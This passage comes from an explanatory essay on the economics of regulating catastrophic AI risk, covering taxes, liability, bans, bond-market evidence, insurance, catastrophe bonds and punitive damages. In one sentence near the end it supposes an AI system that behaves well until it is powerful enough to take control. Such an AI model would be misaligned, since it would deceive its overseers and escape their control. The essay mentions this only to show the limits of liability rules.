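| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that once language models are in classrooms, schools may be unable to remove them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans worries that early tests would show demotivated students and miss the personalised teaching that develops later. He thinks laboratory evidence carries over well for medicines and building materials, where the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI.

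### Paying for harm afterwards

A regulator who can learn might also let firms go ahead and charge them for any harm that follows. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares this with restrictions in a model with two rival AI designs, each of which may be harmful. Research can improve either design, and only use reveals harm. In his main case, a harmful design does more harm than good after one successful round of research and more good than harm after two. Once a design has proved harmful, the government has four options, listed from worst to best:

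- A ban on research stops the harmful design from improving, but firms go on using the version they have.
- A ban on adoption stops the use as well.
- A tax equal to the harm stops use of the weak version but leaves researchers a reason to improve the design until its benefits exceed the harm.
- Liability does the same, and also makes firms that switch to the untested design allow for what they may have to pay if it proves harmful.

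(The tax and liability are sometimes only as good as the option before them.)

Gans ranks the tax below liability because he assumes that, in practice, governments can tax only proven harm. Earlier in the paper, he shows that a tax on expected harm, like Acemoglu and Lensman's, can achieve the best outcome under certain conditions. The two papers are therefore closer on taxes than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly on whether a government can charge firms for a danger that nobody has yet observed.

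The case for liability weakens as the loss grows. Gans caps what firms pay at the surplus the technology generates. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $0.1 billion, or one two-hundredth of that. Liability insurance raises the sum available to victims, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. Gans accepts that very large harm strengthens the case for bans, because no likely improvement in the technology would make up for it.

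The different advice comes from a few assumptions that an analyst can check for each type of harm:

| Assumption | Favours restricting AI first | Favours adopting and responding later |
|---|---|---|
| Where evidence comes from | Time or laboratory tests | Use |
| What users can do once harm appears | Some cannot stop | All can stop |
| How damage changes as AI improves | It grows with productivity | It stays fixed |
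| What firms can pay | Much less than the damage | The full damage |

### Quiet years, near misses and extinction

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns quickly because, if a disaster is going to happen, it will probably happen within a few decades. The same belief rule gives very different results when disasters are rarer.

| Years without disaster | Belief if λ is 5% a year | Belief if λ is 1% | Belief if λ is 0.1% |
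|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 18.4% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |

Making the disaster in their model fifty times rarer and fifty times more damaging leaves the initial expected damage unchanged but delays adoption of the slower technology. The first sector then adopts it after about 68 years instead of 18, and the last after about 700 instead of 43. For most of that time the planner learns almost nothing. Adoption begins mainly because the new technology has become so much more productive than the old one.

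Slow learning does not always favour restriction. In the two-period example, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,200 has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing 12, so adopting now is still worth 0.8. If a planner who cares only about averages would learn hardly anything from a year of waiting, waiting is worth nothing and the planner adopts now. The decision then depends on the expected loss and on any correction for risk or ambiguity.

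Near misses could be more informative than quiet years because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and produces a hundred near misses for every disaster, which averages one near miss every ten years. A safe technology produces a similar false alarm once every hundred years on average. If the initial probability that a technology is dangerous is 20%, ten years without a near miss lowers it to about 9%, while one near miss in that time raises it to about 50%.

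This example uses invented rates and assumes that near misses and disasters have a common cause and that companies report incidents. If companies disclosed only one near miss in five, the same quiet decade would lower the belief only to about 17%. Developers may also fix the fault that an incident exposes, which would make the incident weaker evidence about later systems. Regulators would therefore need reports of each incident's cause and repair, as well as the number of incidents.

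Extinction removes the benefit of learning by doing, because nobody survives to use what was learned. The risk of extinction also weakens the case for gradual adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, damage is proportional to the number of sectors using the technology, so keeping AI to 3% of sectors protects the rest. If a single system could kill everyone, a small rollout might offer little protection. Their model also lets society discover the danger before anyone adopts the technology. That is possible if researchers can find the weakness in a laboratory, but not if it appears only when a system has real power. Trials for extinction risks are useful only if people would survive the worst outcome, as with tests of weaker systems or of systems without access to the outside world.

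### Setting a tax when the damage is unknown

A corrective tax should equal the expected harm from one more unit of the taxed activity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) call the capability, probability and expected harm behind catastrophic risk "inherently speculative". Acemoglu and Lensman's tax formula multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage that firms ignore, so errors in the two estimates compound.

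Suppose a government wants to tax $400 billion of AI computing a year, and estimates of the expected annual damage range from $4 billion to $170 billion, depending on how analysts fit and cap the tail. A uniform tax equal to the expected damage would then range from 1% to about 43%. Even if the average were exact, a uniform rate would tax some systems too much and others too little, because a medical model and a model that can design pathogens may use the same amount of computing.

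The government also has to tax something that it can measure, and Faivre and Cen find a weakness in each candidate:

- A tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process, covers the use of AI services but misses the training of new models.
- A tax on purchases of computing covers training, but large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres.
- A tax on data centres' electricity covers both, but officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing, and firms could move abroad.
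- A size threshold, such as the computing used in training, encourages firms to restructure so that they stay just below it.

Lower rates for systems that pass safety tests would tie the tax more closely to the danger. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much, so regulators would have to keep updating the tests. A tax also lets any firm that pays it continue, which is a serious fault when the harm is irreversible. If a developer releases a dangerous model that anyone can copy, paying tax later will not bring the copies back. A release rule or a licence can directly prevent the release, though someone must still judge which models are dangerous.

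Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of the largest models. The tax would raise money from the firms that gain most, but would not give them a reason to choose a safer design over a more dangerous one with the same profit.

A tax that pays for oversight is easier to set than a corrective tax, because its rate depends on what the oversight costs. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the US standards agency NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards. A 0.25% tax on $400 billion of computing a year would raise $1 billion. A rate that low would do little to discourage a dangerous project, but the money could pay for the tests and incident investigations that a corrective tax would need.

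## Checking the estimate against market and insurance prices

Bond investors and insurers, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they misjudge the future. If investors took the danger from AI seriously, bond and share prices should reflect it, and an analyst could compare those prices, as well as insurance premiums, with the experts' figures. Both comparisons work tolerably for losses that leave people alive and able to collect their money, but badly for the losses that matter most in the earlier sections.

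### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that two opposite expectations about AI should both raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. Leaving out uncertainty about growth, the standard formula is

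r = ρ + δ + ηg,

where r is the real rate, ρ the discount rate, δ the annual hazard of extinction, η relative risk aversion and g the growth of consumption. With ρ at 1%, η at 2, growth of 2% and no hazard, r is 5%. A hazard of 1% a year raises it to 6%, but so does extra growth of half a percentage point. An analyst who sees only the interest rate cannot tell which of the two investors expect.

The evidence for the growth half of the argument is fairly good. Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using yields on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But those data cover ordinary differences in growth, whereas the paper defines transformative AI as growth above 30% a year.

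In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same three economists point out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or investors are badly wrong about it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the risk should raise yields. If money has a probability p of becoming worthless to its owners before a T-year bond pays out, the bond's yield should rise by −ln(1 − p)/T.

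| Probability within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 3.05 |

Low rates are therefore evidence against a 60% chance of extinction within 30 years, but only weak evidence against the survey medians of 5% and 10%, which would raise the yield by at most about a third of a percentage point. The formula's errors are larger than that. It gives a yield of 5% for an economy without AI, while the 30-year inflation-linked US yield was 2.7% in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

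The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new products rather than just more of the old ones, people may still want money in a rich future and save for it. Uncertainty about future income also makes people save more, which lowers rates. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

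### How bonds moved when new models came out

The change in bond yields around AI news may be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi compared yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US Treasury bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

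Yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and it lasted for about six weeks afterward.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields came almost entirely from the 17 releases that looked like faster progress.

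To find out whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 17 "faster" releases, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce so large a change 0.7% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, and 4% of the time in a window of 30. A different test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data instead, gives 3% and 12%. The result survives the removal of any single release, but there are sets of two or three whose removal makes it statistically insignificant. (One date in the sample, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.)

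Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen if the new models made either rapid growth or extinction seem closer. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, which has one representative investor and η = 2, the fall in yields would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of each. The second number is the first multiplied by η, so the same price change is consistent with either.

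An "extreme outcome" in this model is anything that makes money irrelevant, such as extinction or an economy so abundant that nobody needs to save. Both have the same effect on bond prices, so a fall of 0.098 points could mean that investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about abundance.

Both readings are hard to believe once the effects of all 30 releases are added up. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points. Under the second reading, investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, which is about 59% over 30 years, unless the probability kept recovering between releases.

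One test can partly isolate extinction risk by comparing the prices of an ordinary Treasury and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day. If the probability of extinction before that day is p, both prices contain the factor 1 − p, so a change in p alone would not change their ratio. Around the releases, the ratio rose for bonds of nine years and longer, though the rise was only marginally significant. Something besides the chance of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed, possibly expected inflation. The test cannot show how much of the fall in yields came from extreme outcomes, or which kind of extreme outcome mattered.

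Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations, all of which allow yields to fall while expected growth rises:

- The gains from AI go to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a model by Caleb Maresca in which this happens. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares goes from 6% to over 20%.
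- The gains go to wealthy households, which save much of what they receive and so increase the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth improves the US government's finances and makes its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default did not show a matching fall, which counts against this explanation.

None of these explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really disappointing. The probability on another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

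The study is decent evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy. But it can't be used to set the probability of catastrophe in a policy model, because the same data are consistent with less fear of extinction, lower expectations of growth, or a change in who gets rich.

### Booms, hedges and share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Rapid growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and fear of extinction lowers the value of any profit. Two models from 2026 connect AI with the stock market, but readers could mistake the results of either for a price of catastrophe.

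Wachter and Wachter use investment to infer productivity growth in the AI sector. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Spending this much makes sense only if the firms expect it to pay. They compare $2,452 billion of investment over 2024–2027 with an estimated $620 billion of AI capital at the start. If investors just break even, productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

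They then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years, and a chance of about 4% a year after that. With risk aversion of 3, the equity premium (the extra return investors require on shares) rises from 0.39% to 3.53%.

The premium comes from possible booms rather than disasters. In this case each boom raises consumption by about 93%, so a 4% annual chance of one adds roughly 3.7 points to the average return on shares. But investors receive that gain when they are already nearly twice as rich, and at risk aversion of 3 an extra dollar is then worth only about 14 cents to them. They therefore value the 3.7 points at about half a point, and the remaining 3 points or so are the premium. The model also includes ordinary economic disasters, following Barro, but AI does not make them more likely or more severe. An analyst who added the 3 points to an estimate of tail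 losses from AI would be treating possible gains as losses.

The 3-point rise in the premium also comes from a limiting case in which AI has become the entire economy. When AI makes up 8% to 39% of output, as it does in the model after 2030, the premium rises by only 0.03 to 0.6 points. The calculation also starts from what managers believe about productivity, and Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or may be overbuilding because each hopes to win the whole market.

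In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a boom that makes most people poorer. AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gains go to founders and early backers, whose stakes the public cannot buy. Listed AI companies' dividends more than triple, so their shares partly insure against losing one's livelihood. If the annual chance of such a boom is 1%, investors pay 26.5 times dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for others.

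This is closer to a tail loss, since the shares' value comes from the chance that something bad will happen to their buyers. The risk of extinction, however, lowers the price. If a fifth of these events killed everyone, the multiples would fall to 20.5 and 12.0. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of displacement but not of extinction.

AI generated the paper, according to its abstract. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and a preface, in which he warns that one of the three propositions is incorrect as written. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, and the error does not affect the share prices. The share prices follow from the model's equations, but Chen chose the inputs for illustration, and a high price for AI shares could just as well come from expected profits.

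### Payments that nobody would be alive to collect

A trader who is sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years has no good way to profit from the belief. Any contract that pays after extinction is worthless, so nobody will buy it. The trader can borrow money and spend it before then, which is why extinction risk should raise interest rates. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and few people who think the risk is 5% would rearrange their finances around it.

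Catastrophes with survivors affect bond prices in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption, and η is 2. A dollar is worth a hundred times as much after the loss, so a bond that is certain to pay is worth 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times what it would be without the danger. If the 1% is a chance of extinction, the bond is worth 0.99 times as much. If 99 of every 100 such catastrophes kill everyone and one leaves survivors, the two effects cancel and the price does not move at all. (A government might well default after a 90% collapse, which would weaken the first effect.)

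Even where people survive to collect, a price reflects both how likely investors think the loss is and how much they fear it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 after the 90% loss, and nothing otherwise, costs half as much as a safe bond that pays $1 in every case. The implied probability of the loss is about 9% if η = 1, about 1% if η = 2 and about 0.1% if η = 3, all far below the 50% obtained by reading the price as a probability. An analyst therefore has to choose η, the same number that made the risk premium hard to calculate, before inferring a probability from the price. Anyone who uses the 50% as a probability and then adds a risk premium counts risk aversion twice.

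### What an insurance premium is made of

Insurers avoid some of these problems because they price particular losses under written contracts. A premium has two main parts, apart from the insurer's running costs:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × capital held

The capital is money the insurer keeps available for a bad year. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of a $500 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million. If the insurer backs the policy with $500 million, and its investors require an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium is $10 million + $50 million = $60 million. An analyst who used the premium as an estimate of the expected loss would overstate that loss sixfold.

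The $50 million is also not society's risk premium, because it depends on how much capital the insurer must hold and what else that capital could support. If the same $500 million could safely back ten unrelated policies, the charge on each would fall to $5 million, but the danger to the public would be no smaller. Society's risk premium on a $500 million loss is close to zero if the government spreads the loss among enough taxpayers, as Arrow and Lind argued.

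For a real catastrophe, the error is in the opposite direction because the policy has a limit. If the example also includes a 0.1% annual chance of a $2 trillion disaster, society's expected loss rises by $2 billion a year, but the insurer's rises by at most $0.5 million because it never pays more than $500 million.

Insurance claims can also exclude most of the harm from a smaller event. Trout and colleagues think that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers then withdrew their cover. Even a perfectly accurate premium for the direct damage would leave out nearly all of that loss.

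### Loss records, shared failures and heavy tails

AI risk currently has hardly any separate price to examine. Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure is "silent", meaning it falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor include a charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses, which also produces no price.

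AI agents change so quickly that past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use safety tests and simulated attacks instead. This would make underwriting more like the cyber models described earlier, which link test scores to expected damage, but it would also share their weakness in estimating tail losses.

Shared failures are a bigger obstacle to insurance than the lack of records. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim, and holds enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200.

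| | Claims are independent | One fault triggers every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra capital for a bad year | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Cost of that capital at 10% | $9 million | $990 million |
| Total premium | $109 million | $1.09 billion |

The premium is ten times as high in the last column, though the average loss is the same. Trout and colleagues consider failures of upstream model providers uninsurable and advise insurers to exclude them for now. The resulting premiums will be affordable but won't reflect the risk of such a shared failure.

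Spreading risks among many insurers, the usual remedy, can fail when losses have heavy tails. Suppose ten insurers each hold one independent risk with a Pareto tail, then agree to take a tenth of each risk instead. For very large losses, the chance that an insurer's share exceeds a given amount is multiplied by about 10^(1−α), where α is the tail index. Pooling therefore halves that chance when α is 1.30, as in the earlier example, but triples it when α is 0.52, because one enormous loss now hits all ten insurers. Policy limits restore the benefit of pooling, but leave victims to bear the losses above the limit.

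Even so, Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry shares data and builds catastrophe models together. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the market's growth. But the report doesn't claim that ordinary insurance can cover the worst cases. For engineered weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control, it proposes separate arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

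### Catastrophe bonds and compulsory cover

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance. They lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens, and otherwise get it back with interest. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. The money is already in an account when disaster strikes, so a wave of claims cannot bankrupt the party that owes the payout.

A traded AI catastrophe bond would be the closest thing to a market price for a moderate tail loss. Suppose investors receive 6% a year above the safe rate on a bond that they would lose entirely if an AI-enabled attack caused more than $10 billion of damage. Investors who dislike risk want to be compensated for at least their expected loss, so they presumably put the annual probability at no more than 6%. If a panel of experts put it at 15%, the difference would need an explanation. We could not tell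 from the price how far below 6% the investors' estimate was, because part of the return pays them for bearing risk.

A catastrophe bond for AI losses would be hard to write because it might take years to establish whether an AI model caused a blackout, whereas everybody can agree on a hurricane's wind speed. Investors like hurricane bonds because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster could coincide with a crash in AI shares, and investors would charge extra for that risk. No bond could cover extinction, and one that covered the loss of a tenth of world output would need more money than investors could put up.

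Governments could create prices more directly by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, as US law does for the operators of nuclear reactors. Silent cover would then become explicit, insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards, and a small firm could no longer take a large risk knowing that bankruptcy would cap what it paid. The requirement helps only up to the amount that insurers will sell. Private insurers can absorb at most the low tens of billions of dollars, so requiring $1 trillion of cover would in practice be a ban. If the government covers the excess, it has to decide what to charge. An analyst could learn only the officials' assumptions from that price, and setting it too low would subsidise the most dangerous projects.

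### Damages for losses that nobody could pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to the insurance report, has proposed a way to charge firms for the risk of catastrophes too large to insure. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

Suppose a system causes $50 million of damage, and one in a thousand such accidents would have become a $1 trillion catastrophe that no company could pay for. The expected uncollectable loss is $1 trillion/1,000, or $1 billion per accident. The court would add that $1 billion to the ordinary $50 million. A developer who foresees this will spend more on preventing small accidents and will favour precautions that also prevent the large one. Unlike a tax on use, the charge comes after an accident has revealed something about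 the danger, and falls on the firm whose system failed.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. The example requires twenty times, so legislatures might have to change the law. A developer may also be unable to pay $1 billion. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance, but some states do not let insurers cover punitive damages. Firms that face such awards also have more reason to hide near misses, which are the events regulators could learn most from.

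The proposal works only if smaller accidents come first and share a cause with the catastrophe. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control would cause no lawsuits beforehand. A defender of the proposal could reply that many dangers, such as misuse by criminals, would probably give some warning, and that a rough charge for those is better than none.

The court would also need to know how often an accident of this kind becomes a catastrophe. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the right award falls from $1 billion to $10 million. This probability can't be read from market prices, so the judge would have to ask expert witnesses, who would have no more evidence from past catastrophes than the survey respondents had.
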